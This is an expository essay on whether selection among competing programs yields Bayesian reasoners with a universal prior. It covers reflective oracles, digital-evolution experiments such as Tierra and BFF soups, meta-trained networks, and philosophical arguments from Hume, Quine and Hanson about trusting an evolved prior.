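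In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the other players' actual strategies a probability above zero. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games whose players know their own payoffs and choose the best reply to their beliefs. They proved that if those beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other's moves almost perfectly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

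The reason is again dominance. If a robot gives its rival's actual strategy a weight of 1/1000, its forecasts can lose at most about ten bits more in total than those of someone who knew the strategy, so it can't go on making bad forecasts forever.

Giving every player a grain of truth at once is difficult. Suppose Anna's robot assigns probability 0.9 to Ben's robot always playing heads and 0.1 to it tossing a fair coin. Anna's robot therefore plays heads, and it also plays heads whenever both moves seem equally good. Ben's robot learns this and always plays tails. After the first tails, Anna's robot is certain that it faces a fair coin, and it remains certain while losing every round. If its hypotheses included "always tails", it would learn to play tails too. But that would change the best reply for Ben's robot, and the new reply might also be missing from those hypotheses.

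This chase ends only if the list includes the best replies of players who use the same list. The set of all programs doesn't meet this condition, because a Bayesian that considers every program can't itself be a program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that the problem has a long history of impossibility results.

### A device that answers questions about itself

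One solution gives the players an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes oracles that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. For instance, a program can use the oracle to check whether another program will print a 1 with probability above 1/2.

The paper proves that a reflective oracle can answer all such questions consistently, even when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will probably print a 1, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would always be wrong. A reflective oracle instead answers yes at random half the time. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer in that case.

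The same method works for matching pennies. Each robot queries the oracle about the other, gets a random answer and so plays heads half the time, which is the equilibrium.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) applied this to Bayesians in general. They considered every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can generate, and proved that a program with the same oracle can carry out the best policy of a Bayesian whose prior covers all these environments. The set therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesians of the same kind, so each Bayesian assigns the others a probability above zero even though they are equally powerful.

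Even so, a Bayesian in an unfamiliar game may never learn to act well, because it may never try the moves it needs to try to learn how the game works. Leike and his colleagues found that players approach an equilibrium if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true.

No actual robot could have a reflective oracle. The 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth concerns solutions that a program can approach in the limit, meaning that its guesses eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have. It also extends the method to players with different kinds of actions and observations, and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

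Such self-prediction is central to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which considers agents that start with a universal prior and predict their own actions along with their observations. This can change what they do when they meet similar agents. Suppose two copies of a robot must each decide whether to share a food store or raid it. Raiding yields more food whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both raid. A robot that treats the other's choice as fixed will raid, while one that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do may share.

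A robot playing matching pennies can defend itself without an oracle, and with very little computation, by tossing a fair coin for every move. No rival can then expect to win food from it, however much computing power the rival has. The robot needs no prior and learns nothing. It also wins nothing on average, so it needs another source of food, and it can't exploit a rival that always plays heads. Contests of this kind therefore reward prediction only while some robots remain predictable. If Dai's robots got most of their food from one another in this way, the last survivors could include many that tossed coins.

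## Experiments with evolving programs and trained predictors

The argument so far rests mostly on theorems and calculations. The simulations of competing updating rules and of the Baldwin effect started with agents that could already update or learn. Researchers have also let programs compete without giving them that ability, though the contests did not reward prediction. In other experiments, they trained neural networks on so many different sequences that the networks ended up predicting as a Bayesian would, but this involved no competition between networks.

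### Tierra and Avida

In the early 1990s, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held a population of short programs in a simple machine language. The programs competed for processor time and memory, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and only copied itself. Random mutations made its descendants vary.

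Shorter programs soon appeared. According to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In one series of runs, populations of 300 to 1,000 evolved from 80-instruction programs to 22-instruction ones overnight, in a little over 1,500 generations. Other programs became parasites, which lacked code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that were immune to the parasites evolved next, along with hyper-parasites that took processor time from the parasites.

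Tierra selected for fast copying, which works against learning. Suppose copying time is proportional to program length, and a 22-instruction program would need another 22 instructions to learn anything about its surroundings. The short program goes through ten generations while the learner goes through five. If none die, one short program leaves 1,024 descendants and one learner leaves 32, so learning would have to make up a 32-fold difference.

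Avida, a later system, added a reward for calculation. A program that performs certain tasks gets more processor time, so it can copy itself sooner. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study logic functions. For example, a program might receive two strings of bits and have to print a 1 wherever they match. Populations often evolved complex functions that needed many instructions to work together, provided that simpler functions were also rewarded. The complex functions built on simpler ones that had evolved earlier, but no particular intermediate step was essential.

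This supports Dai's remark that actual evolution is a more efficient version of his contest, at least where partial success brings some benefit. But Avida's logic tasks did not require learning, and the winners were specialists. The right output for a given pair of inputs never changes, so a program with the function built in gains nothing by remembering earlier inputs.

### Replicators from random code

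*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that could already copy itself. Its own experiment began with random code, which makes it closer to Dai's. The experiment mainly used a language called BFF, whose ten instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. All other bytes do nothing.

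The population, or "soup", consists of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single 128-byte program, and splits the result in half. The computer does not score the programs. Space is scarce, since a program can spread only by overwriting others.

Programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few soups can have contained a successful replicator from the start. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, replicators still took over in about half of the runs. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite one another.

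Knierim, Versari and colleagues, who include some members of the original team, have since revised this conclusion in *BFF* (2026). The original experiment detected replicators only once they had taken over. The new team built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, and compared the soup with drawing programs at random.

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before a replicator appears |
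|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random draws, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random draws, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Replicators appeared about six times faster through interaction than through uniform random draws, but random draws from a better-chosen distribution produced them much faster still. Interaction was still necessary for replicators to take over the soup. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could combine copied fragments into larger ones, replicators still appeared but did not spread.

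These figures help with the first step of Dai's argument, which relies on some of the random programs being good ones. A BFF program has 512 bits, so a particular one turns up on average once in 2^512 uniform draws. But a replicator of some kind turns up about once in 2^25, because a great many programs can replicate. Estimating the wait from the length of one working program can therefore give a figure that is far too high. The same may be true of Bayesian reasoners, though copying bytes is a much simpler task than weighing hypotheses, and the experiment gives no figure for programs that learn.

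The figures also depend heavily on how programs are drawn. Changing the frequencies of the bytes made replicators about 300 times as common, and changing the language can matter far more. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write had 60 bytes. They designed a variant that needed only 25, but in both languages random soups stayed random even after billions of executions. The difficulty was in finding a replicator, since a hand-written one placed in either soup often took it over.

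Evolution's advantage over random draws also depends on rewards for partial success. Knierim and colleagues tested a search without selection that changed only about one byte in 200 at each step, with all bytes equally likely. It took an average of 950 million tests to find a replicator, compared with 29 million when every program was drawn afresh, because each step tested almost the same program again.

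### Whether the soup could reward prediction

*What Is Intelligence?*, a book by Agüera y Arcas, argues that intelligence is the ability to predict one's environment and oneself, and that life develops it because prediction helps with replication. *Computational Evolution*, an online essay, questions whether the soup supports this. A program that runs first can copy itself over its partner whatever the partner contains, so the winning strategy is to ignore the partner. The essay repeats the experiment with a rule that gives every program a turn to run first. Replicators still arose, but prediction was still useless. The essay suggests that a contest would need several moves for a program to benefit from anticipating its opponent.

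A soup can reward calculation, however. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 microprocessor. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as x² + 1. A program received a number from 0 to 15 and had to calculate the polynomial's value. If it was right for three different numbers, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%, but it still had to copy itself without help.

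Over a million rounds, copying and calculation evolved together. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they displaced programs that did the calculations, so the population could solve fewer polynomials. Later, replicators that needed only a few bytes replaced them, which left room for calculation, and the number of polynomials solved rose again. When solving a polynomial in fewer steps gave a program more chances to interact, some programs evolved to distinguish tests from interactions and run different code in each.

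Cicala and colleagues also found that populations trying to solve one complex polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when they earned rewards for incremental improvements. Complex solutions appeared reliably only when about one pairing in twenty could involve a program from any grid, which let solutions to easier polynomials serve as starting points.

This experiment is the closest of these to Dai's, because it begins with random programs and rewards something besides copying. But the programs never receive the correct answers, so they have no examples from which to infer the polynomial, and only a program with the polynomial built in can pass reliably. Pairings across grids expose descendants to different tasks, which can favour learning, but a general learner would need some feedback within its own lifetime to benefit.

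### Chaitin's evolving software

Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a model of evolution that is simple enough to prove theorems about. It has a single program, which prints a whole number and stops. A program is fitter if it prints a larger number. Each mutation is a random program that rewrites the current one, and a mutation k bits long has a probability of about 2^-k. The new program replaces the old one if it is fitter.

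The Busy Beaver number for N bits is the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print before it stops. These numbers grow faster than any computable function of N. Trying programs at random would take about 2^N attempts to reach the Busy Beaver number for N bits, whereas Chaitin proved that his mutations need only between about N² and N³. For N = 100, this is between ten thousand and a million attempts instead of about 10^30.

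His proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a random program eventually stops. The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to calculate roughly the Busy Beaver number for N bits. The evolving program stores an estimate of Ω that starts too low, and a mutation can raise one digit. To raise the Kth digit, the mutation only has to specify K, which takes little more than log2(K) bits, so it occurs about once in K attempts, ignoring a slowly growing factor. As correct digits accumulate, the program prints larger and larger numbers.

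If a mutation raises the estimate too far, the program runs forever. To reject such mutations, Chaitin assumes an oracle for the halting problem, like the black boxes in Dai's story about the aliens. Dai's argument requires computable environments, so it doesn't cover Chaitin's model. The model also selects for large numbers instead of accurate forecasts. It still shows that keeping partial successes can turn an exponential wait into a far shorter one, as long as something reliably identifies them.

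### Networks trained across many tasks

Experiments with neural networks come closer to testing Dai's claims about Bayesian reasoning and priors. A neural network is a program with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers in small steps that reduce its errors. In the relevant experiments, each training sequence comes from a new task, such as predicting the flips of a coin with a different bias. The network receives the sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next. After training, the adjustable numbers stay fixed, so the network can learn about a new coin only by storing information in its memory.

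If training minimises log loss, the best possible network is a Bayesian. Suppose the designer picks task i with frequency w_i, and this task produces the sequence x with probability P_i(x). The sequence then appears in training with frequency

F(x) = the sum over all tasks i of w_i × P_i(x).

A network that gives sequences the probabilities Q(x) has an average log loss above the minimum by

the sum over all sequences x of F(x) × log2(F(x) / Q(x)).

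This is never negative, and it is zero only if Q equals F. F is a Bayesian mixture whose prior weights w_i are how often the designer chose each task, so the ideal network predicts like a Bayesian with that prior.

For example, suppose a designer trains one network on coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After three heads, the ideal prediction for a fourth is 80%. Another designer trains a second network on fair coins 90% of the time and two-headed coins 10% of the time, matching Anna's prior in the earlier example. The ideal prediction after three heads is then about 74%. The networks could have the same structure and be given the same three tosses, but their training would give them different priors.

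Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close real networks come to this ideal on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the network repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown rewards. Each task lasted 20 steps and was simple enough that the Bayesian answer could be calculated. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian answer, and networks that started from different random settings converged on the same behaviour.

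This supports the claim that survivors would be as-if Bayesians. Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. A Bayesian learning about a coin only needs to remember the number of heads and tails. The researchers trained one network to translate these counts into the original network's memory and another to translate the memory into counts. Translating memory into counts closely preserved the original network's predictions, but translating counts into memory was not always accurate. They also often found no significant difference between trained and untrained networks in how well the translated memories matched. The match between memories is therefore weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning than the match between predictions.

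The result also depends on what training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changes to the training procedure produced agents that, unlike standard Bayesian agents, were sensitive to risk or acted differently when they recognised an unfamiliar situation. A designer can therefore train a network away from Bayesian behaviour as well as towards it, just as selection can favour bet-hedging when risk is shared.

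Large language models, which train on huge collections of text, fit the Bayesian description less well. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, report that Falck and colleagues tested leading language models and found that they systematically violate a rule Bayesian predictions must follow when the order of observations doesn't matter. Under this rule, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In the example with evenly spread biases, the forecast of heads after three heads is 80%. Another head would raise it to 83.3% and a tail would lower it to 66.7%, and 0.8 × 83.3% + 0.2 × 66.7% = 80%.

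Genewein and colleagues answer that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network with enough capacity. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that the near-perfect agreement on coins and levers may not extend to harder tasks.

### Networks trained on random programs

If a network's prior comes from the frequencies of its training tasks, a designer can give it an approximately universal prior by training it on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), using a simple language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained each network on about 64 million sequences.

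To avoid wasting time on dull programs, they sampled instructions with unequal probabilities, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that the distribution is still universal as long as the probabilities are computable, every string of instructions remains possible, and the probability of a string approaches zero as it gets longer. The resulting distribution is what fair coin flips would produce on some other universal machine.

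Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks had lower losses than an upper limit the researchers calculated for the universal distribution's loss. To get that limit, they removed redundant instructions from the program that generated each sequence and used the probability of the shortened program. If that probability were 2^-60, the limit would be 60 bits. But many other programs might print the same sequence, so the universal distribution's actual loss might be only 40 bits. A network with a loss of 50 bits would then beat the limit but still do 10 bits worse than the universal distribution.

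Some of what the networks learned transferred to other kinds of sequence, but accuracy on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks improved only slightly. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, did badly on sequences four times as long as their training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

In a more recent review, Genewein and colleagues argue that varied data such as code, mathematics and human language also push a network to learn the processes that generated them, and they describe large sequence models as among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's method so far. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low log loss does not show that a model weights programs by 2 to the minus their length. A forecaster can do well on a sequence that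 is 90% zeros by giving 0 a probability of 90% each time. The same method gives it no advantage on the binary digits of pi, although a short program prints them. To show that a model has something like a universal prior, researchers would need to test it on sequences that look statistically random but come from simple programs.

Even a perfect result would not confirm Dai's third step, because the experimenters chose the distribution of tasks. Networks trained on random programs approach the universal distribution for the same reason that networks trained on coins with evenly spread biases approach an even prior. If Grau-Moya and colleagues had trained a network on one deterministic sequence, the best network would have been a specialist that always predicted that sequence.

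The designers also reward prediction directly. Their networks do not have to find food or defend themselves, and training provides feedback after every symbol on how to improve. Dai's robots do not improve between generations, and their resources may depend on many things besides their forecasts.

Under proportional growth, evolution would come closer to the training results if the robots faced a long series of separate environments, each generated by a new random program. The robots with the lowest average loss would win, and the best predictor would be the universal distribution, as it is for the networks. Dai puts his robots in only one environment, but it could contain many separate problems. How closely the survivors' priors resembled the universal distribution would then depend on how closely those problems resembled the output of random programs.

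Robots selected in this way could still make large errors in complex environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average log loss exceeds the minimum by a small amount h. On average across environments, weighted by the prior, this gap adds at most about 0.7 × h to the total squared error. But in a single environment of complexity K, it can add an error on the order of h × 2^K.

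For example, suppose h is a thousandth of a bit, and an environment begins with a string to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of 2^-20. Suppose also that this predictor is almost certain of what comes next once it has seen the string. If we replace its next 1,000 predictions after the string with coin flips, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in the roughly one case in a million where the string appears. The average loss therefore rises by less than a thousandth of a bit, but anyone in that environment gets 1,000 useless predictions in a row.

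Designers can reduce this danger by giving an important group of tasks a larger share of the training. Li and Teng show that if the group makes up a tenth of the examples, the added error, averaged over the group, has a limit that depends on that share and not on how rare the tasks were before. A contest provides similar protection only in the environments that robots encounter.

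## Whether selection can justify the survivors' prior

Dai's claim to have "created foundation out of none" explains how a robot that survived the contest came to have its prior. Finney's puzzle also raised the question of whether the robot has any good reason to rely on that prior in the next round. He thought a learner needs assumptions that do not come from evidence, and the results of a contest are more evidence.

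### Explaining a prior and trusting it

Suppose a hypnotist makes Ben believe that it will rain tomorrow. The hypnosis explains Ben's belief but gives him no reason to hold it, and he should probably drop it when he finds out. Now suppose a factory makes thermometers with random scales, dips each one in melting ice and boiling water, and throws away those that read wrong. This history explains why the remaining thermometers are accurate, and it also gives Anna a reason to trust the one she bought. But she also needs to know that the factory had the right readings to compare against, and that a thermometer that works one week usually works the next.

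Dai's contest is more like the factory than the hypnotist, because the environment does the testing and nobody has to know the right answers in advance. But a survivor still needs a reason to expect a prior that has worked to keep working.

Lee Corbin gave an evolutionary answer in the thread that Dai started with his story about the aliens. He wrote that a lot of mathematics is now in our genes because it is a feature of the physical universe, and that our ancestors had to learn it to survive. This would explain why people's mathematical intuitions have served them well so far. But anyone who doubted those intuitions would also doubt the reasoning behind Corbin's account of evolution.

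### The next round

David Hume described the difficulty in the eighteenth century. All reasoning from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. Experience cannot support that assumption, because any argument from past success to future success already relies on it. Hume thought nature had given people an instinct to make this assumption because their survival was too important to leave to reasoning. His explanation was of the same general kind as Dai's, but he did not think it removed the difficulty.

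Suppose a lamp in the contest has been on for a million rounds. Some robots run a program that predicts "on" forever, and others run one that predicts "on" for a million rounds and "off" after that. Both programs have made the same forecasts so far, so under proportional growth all these robots have equal resources. If the second program is 25 bits longer, robots running the first outnumber those running the second by about 34 million to one. Nearly all the survivors therefore expect the lamp to stay on.

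But the first kind outnumbered the second by the same ratio before the contest began. That ratio comes entirely from the coin flips and the language used to read them as programs. The contest would have produced the same survivors even if the lamp were about to go off, so its outcome is no evidence about which kind is right.

A survivor might answer that it has faced such moments before. After a thousand rounds, and again after ten thousand, some robots wrongly expected the lamp to go off. This is true, but it is another argument from past success.

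A robot with the opposite habit could defend its prior in the same way. Suppose Ben's robot expects that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. It loses almost every bet, but it takes these losses as evidence that it will probably win the next one, so it keeps its prior. A prior therefore isn't trustworthy just because it supports its own use.

The two habits differ when they succeed. If someone rigged a roulette wheel so that Ben's robot always won, its success would be a reason, by its own standards, to expect its method to fail. A robot that learns in the ordinary way can keep trusting a method that works and give up one that doesn't. This is an attractive feature in a learner, but it does not show that the lamp will be on in the next round.

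### Quine's evolutionary reply

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed an evolutionary answer in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". To predict anything from past cases, people need a sense of which cases are alike. If Anna burns her hand on a stove, she avoids other stoves, though not everything else in the kitchen. Quine thought some of this sense must be inborn, since nobody could start learning without it. He pointed to Darwin to explain why it should match the way nature works. If the sense of similarity is hereditary, the versions that lead to successful predictions will tend to spread, because creatures that keep predicting badly tend to die before they reproduce.

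Quine meant this to explain, from within science, why induction works as well as it does, not to justify it. He accepted that using the argument as a justification would be circular, since biologists rely on induction to establish the theory of evolution. He also thought philosophers had no more secure position outside science from which to defend induction.

This reply has some value even though it is circular, because the explanation could have failed. Biologists might have found that our inborn sense of similarity developed in conditions that had nothing to do with accurate prediction. People who trusted both the sense and the biology would then have had to trust one or the other less. So it is worth checking whether a way of learning still looks reliable after we use it to investigate its own origin. But Ben's robot might pass a similar check, so the check cannot identify the right prior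 by itself.

Quine also saw that natural selection explains only part of what people can do. Colour stands out in human perception, probably because it helped our ancestors find food, but it matters little in physics. Scientists had to replace their inborn standards of similarity with ones they discovered by trial and error. The same limit applies to priors that merely fit the ancestral environment.

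### What "computable environment" takes for granted

Dai stipulated that the environment is computable. In one respect this is a strong assumption, because it excludes almost every deterministic world. Programs are finite strings, so a list can include all of them, but no list can include every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If a fair coin decided every symbol of an infinite sequence, the probability that some program could generate it would be zero.

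In another respect it assumes very little. A program can generate any finite sequence by storing it, so every possible record of the next million rounds is compatible with a computable environment. The lamp may stay on, go off for good, or flash in any pattern during those rounds. Even a world of fair coin flips is computable, although learning gives no advantage there.

The stipulation does provide a long-run guarantee. In a deterministic environment of complexity K, a reasoner with the universal distribution loses at most about K bits in total. This would be a reason for confidence if the reasoner knew K. If the designer told a robot that K was at most 200, and the robot had already lost 190 bits, it would know that it could lose only about ten more, however long the contest lasted. But Dai sets no limit on K, so a survivor that has lost 190 bits could still lose a million more.

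The survivors also do not know that their environment is computable. Dai knows because he made it so, and so he can say from outside that a broad computable prior suits it. Externalist philosophers hold that a belief can be justified if the process behind it is reliable, even if the believer cannot show this. On that view, selection could give a survivor justified expectations if its environment stays as regular as it has been. Other philosophers require a reason that the believer can recognise, but a survivor would have to use the prior it was questioning to find one.

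Either way, the designer supplied part of the foundation by choosing an environment in which some untested expectations would eventually succeed.

### Treating an origin as evidence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more exact way for a reasoner to take the origin of its beliefs into account. His condition, called pre-rationality, appears in Hanson (2006), *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Economists' standard models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so they have no room for uncertainty about where a prior came from. Hanson adds an earlier set of probabilities, the pre-prior, which covers the different priors an agent might have received. For any event E and any possible prior p,

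pre-prior probability of E, given that the agent receives p = p(E).

The agent should be able to treat the fact that it received this prior as evidence about the world, and reach the same prior by updating on that evidence. Hanson concludes that such an agent must believe its prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different too.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, by Abram Demski, discusses an example from Dai that challenges this condition. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will give other coins a 2/3 or 1/3 probability of landing heads. To be pre-rational, the robot must think that the programmer's coin carried information about all the others. If it knows that the flips are unrelated, the pre-prior probability of heads has to be the same whichever way the programmer's coin landed, so it can't equal both 2/3 and 1/3.

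Hanson's own example, in a passage that Demski quotes, is about siblings. Mendel's rules of inheritance are random and apply equally to siblings, so if optimism were genetic, a person wouldn't be more likely to inherit it when optimism was more appropriate. Someone who learns this, Hanson argues, should stop relying on the part of their optimism that sets them apart from a sibling. Hanson argues more generally that people have no basis for thinking their priors more accurate than other people's unless they think the process that produced their own was better at tracking the truth.

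A contest can provide such a process. Suppose the designer chooses at random between two coins, one that lands heads 2/3 of the time and one that does so 1/3 of the time. Half of the robots always give heads a probability of 2/3, and the other half always give it 1/3. They compete under proportional growth, and the robots that forecast 2/3 end up richer. Each of these robots knows only that its kind won and how long the contest lasted.

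| Tosses in the contest | What this robot should think the chance of heads is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 67% |

Before the contest, a program's forecast of 67% comes from a coin flip unrelated to the coin it is forecasting. After 101 tosses, programs of its kind would almost certainly have lost if the forecast were wrong, so its survival supports the forecast. The table assumes that the designer keeps the same coin after the contest. If the designer were equally likely to switch to the other one, every figure in the table would be 50%. The argument therefore still relies on Hume's assumption, now as part of the pre-prior.

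Whether an origin in selection supports a prior also depends on what the reasoner remembers. An animal that inherits a fear of snakes has no record of its ancestors' encounters with them, so it can learn something new from the fact that selection produced the fear. If a robot remembers all 101 tosses, the fact that its kind won adds no information about the coin and no support for the robot's expectations, because the tosses already determine which kind won.

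Other parts of a survivor's prior may lose support. The robots that expected the lamp to stay on after a million rounds got that expectation from coin flips, and the contest had not yet tested it. By Hanson's reasoning, it seems similar to inherited optimism. A survivor that knows this shouldn't rely on the expectation merely because it was built with it.

### How to become pre-rational

The condition does not determine what such a robot should believe instead. Demski quotes in full Dai's complaint that Hanson defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent that lacks it could acquire it. Dai adds that the ordinary theory of rational choice has a similar gap, since its rule of maximising expected utility gives no guidance to someone whose preferences don't yet fit any prior and utility function.

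*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer gave it an "optimism" parameter. At -100 it would expect constant disaster, and at +100 it would expect heaven. The natural advice is to move towards the beliefs it would have had under other settings, which requires knowing how likely each setting was and how the settings relate to the facts. If the AI works these out using its present beliefs, the parameter may distort the answer.

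Like Hanson, Demski senses something wrong with a robot that knows its beliefs came from an irrelevant coin flip and keeps them anyway. Yet the robot breaks no law of probability, and it has no pre-prior, so it is unclear why a condition stated in terms of one should change its beliefs. Demski suggests that self-correction seems possible in a case where cosmic rays sometimes alter a robot's memory and so change its beliefs. A designer could give the robot probabilities that lead it to repair itself when it finds evidence of a hit, as long as the damage isn't too great. In that case, however, the designer has built in the right response beforehand.

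Hanson replied to Demski that finding a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point is too hard, and that it is reasonable to collect constraints one at a time. Demski answered that he was asking only for some guidance for a robot that is already an ordinary Bayesian. He compared Hanson's proposal to John Nash's first account of equilibrium in games, which didn't explain how players would reach it. Nobody should have demanded that explanation from Nash at the outset, but if people kept failing to find one, that would count against the idea.

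Dai's contest doesn't remove this difficulty. It can eliminate robots with bad expectations about the events it tests, but it gives the remaining robots no way to correct their expectations about other events.

### The robot that becomes a philosopher

Dai imagined a survivor inventing a Schmidhuber-style philosophy, and that philosophy would let the robot satisfy Hanson's condition. If the robot believes that a random program in its own language generated its universe, and that any robot would have good reason to use the matching weights, then the universal distribution is exactly the prior it ought to have.

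In a comment included in *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Hanson says that his condition depends on the information contained in the way an agent came about and doesn't require a rational creator. The philosophical robot therefore needs some connection between the process that produced its prior and the one that produced its world, but it needn't think that its designer was wise. In its philosophy, the robot assumes that both processes favour short programs, which connects them.

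Other robots can do the same. A specialist certain that its lamp will always be on could decide that the only possible universe is one where lamps stay on. A robot that finds long programs more plausible could believe in a creator who prefers them. Each would have a prior that fits its account of the world's origin.

Observation can't show that the survivor is right to think the universe came from a random program, either. A robot that uses the universal distribution only as a prior, without that belief, gives every observation the same probability as the survivor does.

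Dai wondered whether something similar had happened to us. If it had, people would find Schmidhuber's philosophy appealing because it matches the way they learn, whether or not it was true, so its appeal would be no evidence for it. The philosophy could still be true, and someone might have other reasons to believe it, but it could not serve as an independent defence of the prior that inspired it.

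### The aliens' box

In Dai's story about the aliens, which he told two and a half weeks before he described the robots, the machine that protects Earth uses the universal distribution as its prior. No number of successful tests can persuade the machine that the box solves the halting problem, even if that is true.

Dai also explained why the machine assigns a probability of only about 2^-S to a box that works for programs of up to S bits. Such a box would reveal the first S binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, and no program much shorter than S bits can print those digits. The machine's probability therefore approaches zero as S increases. Dai thought a person's probability would level off above zero, because people take seriously the possibility that the box works for programs of any length.

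Dai tried two repairs. The first extends the prior to everything that a computer with a halting box could generate, but it still gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those computers. The second, which he had proposed earlier, measures complexity by the length of an object's shortest description in set theory instead of its shortest program, but it excludes a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory. He ended by asking whether learning from experience can't be formalised, nobody has found the right formal theory yet, or our intuition is wrong.

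Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial intelligence, answered that a finite mind can't tell "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", because no evidence it could understand would distinguish them. He concluded that it should give both the same probability. He thought learning could be formalised if probabilities depended on a particular mind's actual experience. He accepted Dai's contrast between the machine and a person, and attributed it to the use of program length.

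Finney hesitantly sided with the machine. He thought people disbelieve in such boxes because of their deepest views about mathematics and infinity, and he doubted that any finite set of observations could overturn those views. He granted that an ideal learner might be willing to revise every belief. But he concluded that anyone who accepts the universal distribution should regard a genuine box as impossible, like a formula that is obviously both true and false. He also concluded that evidence about the distribution should come from mathematics and logic.

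A robot that defends its prior by its record in a contest can't give this answer. If past successes can support the prior, a box that keeps passing every test must also be able to count against it.

Finney also asked how anyone could test the box. If the aliens had a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check, the box could pass any test using such problems without solving the halting problem. Dai suggested building hard problems from known solutions, but Finney worried that these might be easier than they looked. A finite number of tests can't distinguish a box that always works from one that stops working beyond some size. As with the lamp after a million rounds, only the prior can favour one over the other. Finney added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

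In 2010, when Dai returned to the subject in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a reader made that last point more precisely. The universal distribution covers every computable way of predicting, including whatever method a person uses. Suppose the rule "later checks will agree with the box" takes 60 bits. By dominance, the machine would lose at most about 60 bits more than someone who followed that rule from the start. It would soon expect the box's answers to pass later checks, even though it never believed that the box could solve the halting problem. Another reader, who had sided with Dai, conceded after noticing that the prior covers programs that generate observations, and that these needn't generate whole universes.

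Dai replied that good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. He described a game in which players bet on a sequence that is all 1s except for 0s at rounds given by certain Busy Beaver numbers. A correct bet on 0 pays so much that betting on 0 is worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds 2^-100. After each 0, the machine bets on 0 at many rounds with short descriptions, such as twice the number of the round that just produced a 0. A person who has guessed the pattern knows that the next 0 is vastly further away and doesn't make these bets. The machine's forecasts are almost right, but at these odds a tiny error is enough to change the bet.

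A critic objected that Dai had given the person the advantage of suspecting Busy Beaver numbers, and that someone who suspected them everywhere would do badly in other worlds. Dai answered that he needed only one example to refute the claim that the machine does at least as well as any computable agent even when the environment is uncomputable.

Selection acts only on what robots do, so the reply about forecasts matters more to the contest than the machine's beliefs do. A survivor that met a halting box could learn to use it, but its prior would still be wrong about what the box was, and no contest over forecasts would correct that error.

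### Why people can doubt the universal prior

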